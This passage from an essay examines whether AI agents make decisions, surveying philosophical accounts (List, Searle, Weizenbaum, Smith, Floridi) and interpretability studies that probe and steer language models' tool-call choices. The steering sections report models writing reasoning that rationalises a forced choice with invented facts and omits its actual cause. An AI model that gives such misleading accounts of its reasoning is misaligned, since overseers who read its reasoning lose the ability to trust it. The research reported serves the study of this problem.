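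Suppose the agent booking a train to Lyon reads that the 8 o'clock is delayed and books the 7 o'clock. One possible cause of the booking is the exact micro-state of the network, meaning all the numbers in its activity at that moment. This micro-state guarantees the booking, so it satisfies the second counterfactual. It fails the first because, if the delay notice had contained an extra comma, the numbers would have been slightly different and the agent would still have booked the 7 o'clock.

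Another possible cause is a state that represents the 8 o'clock as arriving too late. This state satisfies both counterfactuals if the agent would book the 8 o'clock without it, and with it would book the 7 o'clock no matter how the railway had worded the notice. The engineer's calculation is still correct, but it doesn't identify what made the difference.

List argues that the same system can be described at different levels. A computer can be described as electricity flowing through microchips or, at a higher level, as running a word processor, and software engineers need the higher-level description. The lower-level description does not make the higher-level one false. The same is true of people, whom we can usually influence more effectively with information and motives than by interfering with their brains.

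To find out whether a given model contains a state that satisfies both counterfactuals, researchers alter the network's internal activity and observe what it does. If the bookings turned out to depend on a mix of surface cues, such as the word "delayed" near a number, the agent would lack causal control in List's sense, at least over its choice of train.

Under List's definition, consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. In his view, a system that acts only when prompted can still be an agent while it works, and he compares its idle periods to an animal's hibernation.

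### Determinism and chance

If the sampler always takes the highest-scoring token, the weights and the input text determine the output, so it may seem that the system never had an alternative.

Many philosophers would not see this as a threat to free will. List cites a survey of professional philosophers in which almost 60% described themselves as compatibilists, who hold that free will is compatible with determinism. But some compatibilists defend that view by denying that free will requires alternative possibilities. List accepts that requirement, so he needs a different argument.

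List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose a refund system without random sampling faces a situation described as "the customer has lost the receipt but has a good record". Many different messages fit this description, and each puts the network into a slightly different micro-state. Say that micro-states *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to "approve" and *s*₃ leads to "ask". Both outputs are then possible given the higher-level description, even though each exact micro-state allows only one. List argues that the best higher-level explanation of a system can therefore be indeterministic even when every process underneath is deterministic. He holds that the alternatives that matter for free will are those at the level of agency.

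One might object that this only reflects ignorance. If the network was in fact in *s*₃, it could not have approved the refund, whatever anyone knew about it. List would say that "could" means something different in talk about choices, but the objection does show that his point about levels establishes little on its own. The visible state of a tossed coin also leaves open which side it will land on, yet the coin chooses nothing. The requirement of intentional agency excludes the coin, since ascribing beliefs to it explains nothing about how it lands.

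The argument from determinism also applies equally to brains and computers. If a brain is deterministic, a person in exactly the same brain state would do the same thing again, and anyone who thinks this rules out choice in machines should think it does in people too. If a brain is not deterministic, some chance enters into what it does, but plenty of chance enters into what language models do too.

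Adding randomness to a system does not make it able to choose, however. Suppose a random-number generator makes a thermostat do the opposite of what it should one time in ten. The thermostat is less predictable and worse at heating the room, but no closer to making a decision, because the random number does not depend on what effect the heating would have.

Chance does not rule out choice either. A woman who tosses a coin between two good restaurants has already ruled out the bad ones. Suppose information about the delay raises the agent's probability of booking the 7 o'clock from 0.03 to 0.98. The sampler will occasionally produce a foolish booking, but the information still largely determines what the agent books. Chance matters more in the earlier refund example, where "approve" had a probability of 0.66 and "refuse" 0.24. Two identical customers could get different answers, and only the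 random draw would explain the difference. Here the network's internal state controls the odds but not the individual result. List allows for such differences in control, since he thinks that control, and so judgements of free will, may come in degrees.

The sampler's randomness is usually deterministic as well, because most programs use pseudo-random numbers. A formula computes these from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. Abel and colleagues point out that one can draw the boundary of a learning system to include or exclude the pseudo-random number generator. The system is deterministic if the generator and its seed are inside the boundary, but if the generator is outside, the same system receives draws that it cannot predict. It would be strange if a system's ability to choose depended on where somebody drew this boundary.

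Predictability doesn't rule out choice either. List prefers drinks without alcohol, so his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

### The stochastic parrot

Someone could accept all this and still deny that language models contain anything like a belief. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning". They called such a system a stochastic (random) parrot.

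Bender and colleagues argue that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and that a model trained only on text has access only to the forms. On their account, its output therefore does not rest on an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. The text seems coherent because people interpret language by building a partial picture of whoever produced it, even when there is nobody to picture. They also cite studies that removed accidental cues from tests of language understanding, which in their view show that the models of the time had passed without understanding anything.

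If they are right about current models, the booking agent doesn't represent trains or arrival times, so it makes no goal-directed decisions, however good its bookings are.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reply that a system's task does not settle what happens inside it. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. Similarly, a model trained only to predict tokens might keep track of what is true because this improves its predictions. For example, a network could in principle complete "4,817 + 2,356 =" correctly by storing the sums of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but a procedure for adding takes far less space and gives the true answer, 7,173.

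Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that tracking the truth does not always help. They cite models of evolution in which an organism does better by misjudging the payoffs, or by forming no beliefs at all. A language model also has to predict text by people who are wrong, and for that it may be more useful to represent what people commonly believe than what is true. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter". They do not claim to have shown that a model's predictions rest on a world model, but they suggest investigating this by looking for latent variables, quantities that a predictor uses without observing, such as a coin's bias when predicting its tosses.

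Levinstein and Herrmann's own experiments showed how hard it was to find out whether a language model represents truth. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activity of LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. The probes were right 81 to 83% of the time on scientific facts that were not in their training data. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it to only 53 to 60%. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that merely accompanied truth in the training examples. The results leave open whether the model represented truth in some way that the probes missed.

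Later work has clearer standards. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like, and *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies four of them to language models. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth. Pushing the models' internal activity in directions found by probes reliably changed their behaviour, and probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects. The models were only moderately coherent. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a language model contains nothing but word forms. They support ascribing beliefs on accounts that require only that a state play the role of a belief. A philosopher who also requires understanding could accept every measurement and still deny that the models have beliefs.

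Defenders of the phrase "stochastic parrots" no longer all mean the same thing by it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the criticism fails on some readings and holds on others, because nobody defined it clearly. It also mentions that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, now says that "AI systems" do not count as stochastic parrots. Bender's view has changed less. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she says that people imagine a mind behind the text when there is none.

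Bender also has a practical objection to phrases that present a system as an agent. Bender and Inie (2026) argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that such phrases hide the people who build and use the system and who should answer for what it does. They quote the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. It is fair to demand the same of the word "decide", and List's two counterfactuals can meet that demand because they test whether an internal state makes the difference between one booking and another, whatever the state is called.

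### Whether List's test is too easy

List's test for intentional agency is more open to McDermott's complaint, because almost anything can look goal-directed. Abel and colleagues argue that every system with inputs and outputs can be explained in terms of a goal. If a broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, an observer can say that is its goal, and can say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. They also cite research on inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour, which shows that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for everything, since the agent then has no reason to prefer one act to another. To exclude silly goals, an observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple or useful explanations. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary and conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame of reference.

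List does add the principle that we should ascribe free will to a system only where viewing it as a choice-making agent explains it clearly better than any alternative. This excludes the thermostat. In his view it also excludes a chess computer, because one can describe the computer as a function that takes each board position to the next.

The exclusion of the chess computer is less convincing. The function covers far too many positions to write out as a table, so in practice people specify it by describing how the program scores positions and searches for the best. List concedes in a footnote that such a description may not eliminate choice. He also suggests that a very complex AI system could qualify as having free will if explanations that don't refer to beliefs and goals were "practically infeasible". But what is feasible depends on who is explaining. If researchers found a simple account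 of how a network works, the case for its free will would be weaker on List's test, even though the network had not changed. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed, but this reply can't defend Dennett's original definition.

Language models, unlike chess computers, learn from text about people, and the intentional stance predicts people well, including fictional ones. A reader can predict what a miser in a novel will do by ascribing greed to him, although the text itself has no desires. When a model continues a story about a miser, the same ascription predicts its output equally well. Success from the intentional stance is therefore weaker evidence of desires in a language model than in a dog, because dogs do not learn their behavior from descriptions of dogs.

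List does not claim that any current system meets the three conditions. He writes that he aims to set out criteria, not to settle such cases, and he contrasts his position with that of Frank Martela, who argued in 2025 that agents built on language models already have "functional free will". Of the three conditions, causal control depends least on how generously an observer interprets the system, because experimenters can change an internal state and see whether the act changes with it. But suppose a model playing a miser has access to a bank account, and weakening its internal representation of greed makes it pay its bills. Its payments would then depend on a represented desire, as causal control requires, but a philosopher could still ask whether the desire belonged to the model or only to the character it was playing.

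## Accounts that ask for more: own goals, understanding and judgement

Several writers set a higher standard for decisions than List's three conditions. Some require the chooser to have its own goals, some require understanding, and others require judgement.

A more capable version of the train-booking agent can serve as a test case for all these accounts. Suppose it has worked for the same traveller for a year. It keeps notes on her trips, including one where she missed a six-minute connection and was furious. It can read her calendar, pay with her card, and write, save and reuse small programs. She now asks it to book a train to Lyon that arrives before noon.

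### Goals that come from staying alive

For Barandiaran and Almendros, a bacterium that swims towards sugar is an agent and ChatGPT is not. They apply three conditions, which Barandiaran set out with two colleagues in 2009:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings. The bacterium's metabolism builds the membrane that encloses it.
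- Normativity: some things are good or bad for the system because of what it needs in order to keep existing. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, whatever an observer thinks.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is itself the source of what it does. The bacterium acts when it swims to the sugar, but not when a current carries it there.

The booking agent fails the first condition because a company keeps it running on computers that the agent neither built nor maintains. It also fails the second, because nothing bad happens to the agent if the train arrives late and the traveller misses her meeting. Its tendencies come from an error measure and rewards that developers chose.

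The third condition is harder to apply. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a plain chatbot as purely reactive, in that a prompt pushes it and it rolls downhill to the next output. But an agent's outputs join the record that shapes its later outputs, so Barandiaran and Almendros grant that such systems can partly escape this reactivity "by rewriting the landscape they roll through".

They conclude that language models are "interlocutor automata", machines that can hold up one side of a conversation and give people access to an enormous body of digitised writing. In their terms, such a machine performs operations, not actions. An operation has a purpose only for whoever defines it, while an action has a purpose for the agent that performs it. The booking looks purposeful because the network learned from the writing of people who had purposes.

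This verdict applies to autonomous decisions, in which the goals must be the system's own, and not to weaker senses of "decision". Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these automata can take goals stated in ordinary language and partly check whether the results match them, which is much of what a goal-directed decision requires.

Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They write that a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, and they take this as a sign that it has no norms of its own. But they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A booking agent that uses such a model can detect that it has picked the wrong date and correct it without the traveller prompting it. Barandiaran and Almendros can still say that the agent doesn't care about getting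 the date right, and no improvement in its error-checking would refute that.

One objection is that people often decide against their own survival. A hunger striker harms her body on purpose, and few people would deny that she made a decision. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that human norms don't come only from metabolism. They describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through the person's actions. This mesh gives rise to the person's identity and to norms that can outweigh biological ones. On this account, the hunger striker is maintaining herself as someone who stands up for a cause.

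On this account, habitual decisions are just as much decisions as deliberate ones. A woman who takes the 7:40 to work every morning without thinking about it is acting from a habit that she formed through her own earlier acts and strengthens with each trip.

However, if self-maintenance can mean keeping up a pattern of behaviour, software might be capable of it. For example, if the booking agent had to pay for its server out of the fees it earned, it would stop running if it worked badly. It would still depend on people to build the server, but people also depend on others, such as farmers, to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros suspect that systems like today's may never meet some strong requirements, such as having a living body, but they also write that a genuine digital agency may still be open for discovery. If so, making the agent better at booking trains would not bring it any closer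 to that agency, because its continued existence would have to depend on what it did.

A reader can also reject the theories behind the three conditions, which hold that minds depend on living bodies. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that an older tradition, which treats thinking as drawing inferences from representations of the world, can easily classify language models as agents. For example, someone who reads that it will rain and knows that umbrellas keep people dry can infer that they should take one, and language models can easily make that inference. Anyone who holds the older view has no reason to accept that the booking agent makes no decisions.

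### A past that shapes what it wants

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) sets a less demanding standard, which requires neither life nor consciousness. It starts from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It can be up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. A Mars rover does impressive things by itself, but nothing is up to it, because people prescribe whether and how it explores. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil call such a system self-driven. An agent's acts are also authentic, meaning that they stem from what that particular individual has experienced and learned.

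In their model, what an agent does always depends on the history it has access to, its repertoire of possible acts, and its environment, and its acts then change all three. The agent also forms new goals while it pursues the ones it started with. A capuchin monkey, for example, learns from other monkeys to crack open food with a stone, and may then start cracking open any object it finds.

Bacteria do not meet this standard, because single-celled organisms seem to react according to their kind rather than their individual past. They do meet the standard that Barandiaran and Almendros use, so this one is not simply a weaker version of it. The two standards could also give different results for machines.

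In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil found that language models fell short, and they used two systems to explain what was missing. One was Coscientist, which other researchers had built around OpenAI's GPT-4 and which could plan and run chemistry experiments. It had tools for searching the web, reading technical documents, running code and operating laboratory equipment, but it could not add to them, and its memory reset after each experiment.

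The other system was Smallville, a simulated town in which each character had a language model and a growing record of its experiences. The researchers prompted one character to organise a Valentine's party. She invited nine others, three of whom passed the invitation on, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their model inside the simulation. The researchers who built the town claimed less, comparing the characters to animated Disney figures that are believable without being genuine agents. The experiments support only this smaller claim. Characters became less believable when the researchers removed their ability to reflect or plan, which is evidence of what people find convincing but doesn't establish whether the characters' goals were their own.

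Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil proposed combining the two designs into systems with tools that work in the real world, a lasting memory, and the ability to make new tools or learn new uses for old ones. They thought such systems might exist by the time their paper came out. Voyager already came close within the computer game Minecraft. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that it explored the game's world without human help. One part proposed harder and harder tasks, and another stored the skills Voyager had written for itself so that it could combine them later.

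The booking agent has the same features outside a game. Its notes give it a history, its saved programs add to what it can do, and the railway is a real environment. Since the missed connection, it has also started rejecting tight connections, although the traveller never asked it to. It is debatable whether this is a new goal or only a better way of serving the old one, but the same is true of the monkey, whose interest in cracking things open began as a way to get food.

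Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to regain his agency. If his notes can restore his agency, it is hard to see why an AI agent's notes cannot count as a past merely because they are in a file outside the network.

Millière and Buckner write that whether "agent" is the wrong word for these systems depends on how much one includes in the notion of agency. But a language agent's behaviour still goes back to a prompt that a human wrote, so it lacks "pure agential autonomy". Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would not count the prompt's human origin against it. In their model, every autonomous system gets its first goals from something else, either a programmer or, metaphorically, mother nature. Nobody chooses to feel hunger, and a travel clerk who books a train to Lyon gets that goal from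 a customer. If a goal that came from outside could never become one's own, people would have very few goals of their own.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's better reason for doubt is that developers closely monitor what chatbots learn from users, and prescribe what they should learn and how. Parents and schools do something similar to children, but they can't delete the memories they dislike, as the traveller or the company that runs the booking agent can with the agent's notes. How far the agent's past belongs to it may therefore depend more on how often people edit those notes than on what the agent can do.

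### Understanding

The best-known argument that computers understand nothing is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook and passes back the characters it specifies. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man has no idea what any of the slips mean. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding, because the man follows one without understanding Chinese.

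Searle's Chinese room bears on goal-directed decisions because these depend on represented outcomes. If the man in the room followed the booking agent's program, he might receive a slip with the news that the 8 o'clock train is delayed, work through the rules, and send out an order for the 7 o'clock. A different slip would have led to a different order. If "represented" means only that something inside the system stands in for the delay and guides what the system does, the room can make goal-directed decisions. If it means that the delay must mean something to the system, a follower of Searle will say that the symbols represent a delay only to people who can read them.

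Philosophers call the second kind of meaning "derived". A road sign means "stop" only because drivers and lawmakers take it that way. Barandiaran and Almendros place language models in this category because a model's output gets its meaning from the training text, which got its meaning from the people who wrote it.

The most common response to Searle is the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of the room, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that the whole system, including the rulebook and paper, fails to understand it. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

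That answer is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes that the man has access to everything that goes on in his head. If he really ran such a program from memory, he would contain a process that could discuss Chinese poetry, but he couldn't say what it was discussing. Defenders of the systems reply can hold that this process understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

The size of the program also makes the man's point of view a poor guide. Barandiaran and Almendros estimate that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed about 350 trillion arithmetic operations to write a short summary of an essay. A person working 40 hours a week, at ten seconds per operation, would take around 500 million years to do the same. They suggest that intuitions that worked for a small room may not be reliable at this scale. This weakens Searle's argument but doesn't show that the program understands,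 since an enormous process, such as the weather, can still understand nothing.

If Searle is right, no added capability would make a program understand. He objected to programs as such, so more memory, better tools or even a robot body with cameras would only give the man more slips to process. Experiments on the network would not settle the question either, because Searle could accept every finding about which internal states guide a booking and still deny that the system understands. He thought some machines can understand, since he regarded the brain as a kind of machine, but he attributed the brain's understanding to its biology rather than to its running the right program.

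People usually understand what they are choosing, as when they book a train, so most human decisions pass this test, but some don't. A tourist who ticks a box on a form in a language she can't read has picked one of two options, and may owe money as a result, without knowing what she agreed to.

### Judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, worried from experience about what people would entrust to computers. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns and turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

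In his 1976 book, Weizenbaum separated deciding from choosing. Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes deciding as a computational activity that can ultimately be programmed, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotion. He therefore granted what the three-step argument denies. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, although he compared this to flipping coins in a very sophisticated way, in a passage quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA. He argued that nobody ought to give them such tasks. They might even reach correct decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

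Weizenbaum had given part of the reason why the basis for a computer's verdict matters even when the verdict is right. In 1972 he warned that once no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it. A prisoner can ask a judge for her reasons and appeal if they are bad, but the woman in the SCHUFA case could not get such reasons for her credit score. This is a good argument for requiring reasons in court, but a weaker one for the "always and necessarily" claim that no computer could ever have acceptable reasons.

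Brian Cantwell Smith's talk abstract, *Reckoning and Judgment*, draws a similar distinction, but between reckoning and judgement. Reckoning is the calculating kind of rationality at which computers excel. Judgement is dispassionate, deliberative thought that is "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and appropriate to the situation. Smith expects AI to produce reckoning systems that change the world, but he thinks nothing in AI as currently conceived comes near judgement. In his book on the subject, he adds that a system with judgement would have to care about the difference between the world and its own representations of it.

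Smith and Weizenbaum agree that judgement takes more than calculating well, but they do not mean quite the same thing by it. Weizenbaum's judgement has room for emotion, while Smith's is dispassionate, though not indifferent. Frank den Hond, a professor at the business school Hanken, applies Smith's view to language models. He writes that many decisions are "tough calls" in unique situations, where someone has to weigh conflicting values, and that AI systems are good at processing data but incapable of judgement. He repeats a remark attributed to the philosopher John Haugeland, that computers "don't give a damn".

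Suppose the traveller has told the booking agent never to spend more than €80. Her mother is taken to hospital in Lyon, and the only train that would arrive before visiting hours end costs €190. A good human assistant would ring her, or buy the ticket and explain later. The agent may well do the same, since its training text contains many people who put a sick parent before a budget. Smith would argue that even if the agent does exactly what a thoughtful person would have done, its act is still reckoning, because it has no stake in whether the mother and daughter see each other.

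Smith and Weizenbaum can therefore both accept that the agent makes goal-directed decisions. They deny it a kind of decision that is closest to an autonomous one but requires more than having goals of one's own. A swindler pursues his own goals with skill, but this alone does not give him good judgement.

Many human decisions also fail this standard. The woman on the 7:40 does not deliberate, let alone with ethical commitment. A clerk who refuses refunds by applying a formula is reckoning, and so is a judge who reads a fine off a table. A defender of the standard can reply that people are capable of judgement even when they do not use it. If a colleague collapsed on the platform, the woman would miss her train to help, and the clerk might reconsider if a customer asked.

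This defence works, but it moves the question from single decisions to the system that makes them. We can then ask whether the booking agent also departs from its routine when something more important comes up. In many cases later systems can, and developers can test for it. If this behaviour is evidence of judgement in the clerk, it should also be some evidence of judgement in the agent, though weaker, because the agent learned from descriptions of how considerate people behave. If no behaviour could ever count, judgement would be as untestable as Searle's understanding. Smith's cautious phrase "as currently conceived" would then leave room for later systems to have judgement, but no test could show that one did.

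### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, takes almost the opposite approach. In 2007 he predicted that people would delegate "memories, decisions, routine tasks" to artificial agents, and in 2023 he described systems like ChatGPT as agency without intelligence. As Barandiaran and Almendros summarise his view, everything that exists is informational, and an agent is something that can perform certain actions without outside control.

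The booking agent easily meets Floridi's definition because it can search, compare and pay without anyone directing each step. Searle's room would also meet it if connected to a payment system, since the definition does not require understanding. Floridi uses "autonomy" to mean independence in operation. That independence is enough for selection, the weakest of the three senses, and is compatible with goal-directed decisions, but it does not make the goals the system's own.

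Barandiaran and Almendros find this too liberal. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, but being blown against it by the wind is not, and they argue that a system's outputs need more than independence to count as actions. They also reverse Floridi's description of AI as agency without intelligence. In their view, language models draw on an enormous amount of collective human intelligence but have no agency, so "(collective) intelligence without agency" would describe them better.

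This disagreement is partly about words. Both sides can agree that the booking agent has no goals rooted in its own life and that it can spend the traveller's money while she sleeps. Floridi's use of "agent" emphasises the second fact, while theirs emphasises the first. But their objection exposes a gap in his definition. A lift that answers calls also works without anyone directing it, so independence alone does not distinguish it from an agent that can rewrite its plan when a train is cancelled. Distinguishing them requires asking whether their actions depend on represented outcomes.

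Almost all ordinary human decisions meet Floridi's standard, including the thoughtless ones.

### Why a lack of agency is no reassurance

On one point, these accounts support people who expect little danger from AI. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that AI's lack of autonomy may be a safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms would be a powerful assistant but could also revolt.

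A system without such norms may still be unsafe. Weizenbaum's objection was about which tasks people should hand over to computers and who would answer for the results. In arguing that computers should be kept out of the courts, he must have assumed that their verdicts would affect people. Den Hond warns that serious problems can follow when people mistake data processing for judgement, and he holds people responsible for the meaning they read into a model's output.

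Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reach the opposite conclusion to the three-step argument. If language models only resemble agents, they write, people should keep fail-safes and check the output, because nobody can expect a machine to understand why something is wrong or to care about anyone's well-being. They think people could give more responsibility to a system that was an agent like us, but need to supervise other systems more closely.

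Barandiaran and Almendros also describe how things can go wrong even if a system has no agency. A person chatting with the system can ignore a wrong answer, but mistakes build up when no person is involved. They imagine an automated baker that is 98% accurate and still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour into the fridge instead of the oven.

They also worry about systems that work as intended. Those who can afford the most computing power may command large numbers of language automata, while everyone else gets a cheaper and worse version. Rulers and employers have always depended on people to carry out their orders, and those people have sometimes refused. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that automata remove humans, along with their capacity for disobedience and resistance, from the sources of power.

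## Planning and choice inside the network

The booking agent's behaviour on a routine trip can't reveal whether its network compares the results of its options. Researchers can look for such a comparison in the network's internal activity, the vectors it computes at each layer. Their findings bear only on goal-directed decisions and can't establish that a goal is the system's own.

### Reading a choice and changing it

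To build a probe, a researcher runs a model on many requests, records the activity at one layer, and notes what the model did each time. The probe multiplies each recorded number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. If the probe can predict what the model will do on new requests, the activity contains information about the choice.

A probe that predicts a network's output shows only a correlation, because the network may never use the information the probe detects. Suppose a shop's German customers tend to keep their receipts, so its refund model approves more of their requests. A probe that had learned only to detect German would predict approvals fairly well, even if the language of a request had no effect on the outcome.

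Researchers can test for a cause by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's activity and checking whether its behaviour changes. One common way to find a direction is to average the activity over the cases where the model did one thing and subtract the average over the cases where it did the other. If the averages are (3, 1) for approvals and (1, 1) for refusals, the direction is (2, 0), and adding it once turns the state (1.5, 0.8) into (3.5, 0.8). If the model now approves a request it would otherwise have refused, something along that direction affects its choice. A large change to the activity can also break the network, so a good experiment includes a change of similar size in an unrelated direction.

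Probing a network's activity and editing it can give very different results. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that plays a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained one probe to predict which way the player would leave each square, and it scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. But when they edited the activity to change the probe's prediction, the player's behaviour changed to match in only 7% of cases. A second probe, which predicted the direction in which boxes would move, scored 86, and the same kind of edit worked in 49% of cases.

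Researchers often score probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for tool use gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three requests where the model called a tool, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two requests where it didn't. The probe ranks five of the six positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

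### A choice that appears before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a reasoning model decides before or after it thinks. They studied how two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, with about four and nine billion weights, choose whether to call a tool. Their two sets of test requests, When2Call and BFCL, mix requests that the available tools can handle with requests that they can't.

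A probe that read the activity just before the first word of reasoning had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test, and above 0.95 in three of them. Its AUROC dipped soon after reasoning began and rose to nearly 1 by the end. The choices it read at the start and end matched more than 80% of the time. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, showed a similar pattern, but Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer it.

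They steered the other two with the method of averages, using activity from before the reasoning. For each direction of push, they used 100 requests that they had not used to build the probe or the steering direction. The table shows the share of choices that changed under the strongest push.

| Model | Test | Pushed away from calling a tool | Pushed towards calling a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
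| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Weaker pushes usually changed fewer choices, and in one GLM setting they changed only 3%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. The 49% figure is slightly uncertain because another table in the paper lists 45 changed choices for the same setting.

When steering changed a choice, the accompanying reasoning was often bad. One user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. With steering, it also noted that it couldn't play music, but then concluded that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100", and did that.

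Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models sort the responses into six categories. For Qwen on When2Call, the judges agreed on the category of 58 choices that had changed towards a tool call. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied mainly on invented facts, default values or user intentions. In the other five, it included an obstacle but gave weak grounds for dismissing it. For pushes away from tools, the judges agreed on 27 changed choices, of which 18 mainly showed longer hedging and only seven showed a smooth argument for the new choice. "Rationalisation" therefore describes the unwarranted tool calls better than the omitted ones.

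Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the steering direction from activity before the reasoning, but they applied it both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The flips therefore show that this direction affects the choice, but not that the choice was already fixed when the reasoning began. A sharper test would apply the direction only once, before the model writes its first word.

The written reasoning also seems to have some effect. On When2Call, the strongest push towards a tool changed 62% of Qwen's choices with reasoning switched on, but only 29% with it switched off. However, Qwen writes more words under the push when it reasons, so the difference could come from the arguments it writes or only from the longer exposure to the push.

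Whether to call a tool is also a simple choice, which a network may be able to make without writing anything. A model is more likely to depend on its written reasoning in a long calculation, where each line uses the result of the line before. Even so, the "Baby Shark" case should worry anyone who supervises a model by reading its reasoning, because the text gave a reason for changing the volume but left out the actual cause, which was the researchers' push.

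### Choosing between tools

In *Tool Calling Is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool a model picks, rather than whether it uses one. For each of 15 invented tools, such as one for weather and one for news, they averaged the network's activity over two or three example requests. Subtracting one tool's average from another's gave a direction from the first tool to the second. They added this direction to the network's activity once, at the last word of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

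In eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs, on requests not used to compute the averages. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1% of pairs. Random pushes of the same length switched at most three of the 210 pairs. The tools' names explain part of the shortfall. The push can change only the first fragment of a name, so it can't turn "get_weather" into "get_news", and this limit alone rules out 45 of the 210 pairs.

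Such a push might work only by making one word more probable at the end, which would show little about how the network picks a tool. Wu and colleagues tested this in three models by removing the part of the direction that raises the scores of the tools' names. Steering then almost stopped working at the last layer. But in the middle layers where the full direction had most clearly outperformed one built only to raise those scores, steering kept at least 92% of its switches from one tool to another. The direction in those layers therefore carries information about the choice of tool that comes before the choice of word.

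After a successful switch, some models also adapted the rest of the call to the new tool. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B towards a music tool during a request to translate "hello" into French, it asked the tool for a song called "hello". Giving a model the tool's name directly had a similar effect. As with the reasoning about "Baby Shark", the later text fitted a forced choice.

The method is imprecise. It never switched between near-synonyms such as "send_email" and "send_message". On ToolBench, a collection of real tools, it reached the intended tool in only 23 to 37% of pairs, though it usually reached the right subject area, such as finance.

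### A decision or a reflex with a story attached

The early signal for a tool call can be read as a trained habit that the topic of the request sets off, followed by a paragraph of justification. Similarly, a patient's leg kicks when a doctor taps her knee, and any reason she gives afterward comes too late to be the cause. In support of this reading, Wu and colleagues found that a separate program that saw only the text of the request could identify the right tool about as well as a probe that read the network's activity. Some of what a probe detects may therefore be the topic of the request rather than a choice.

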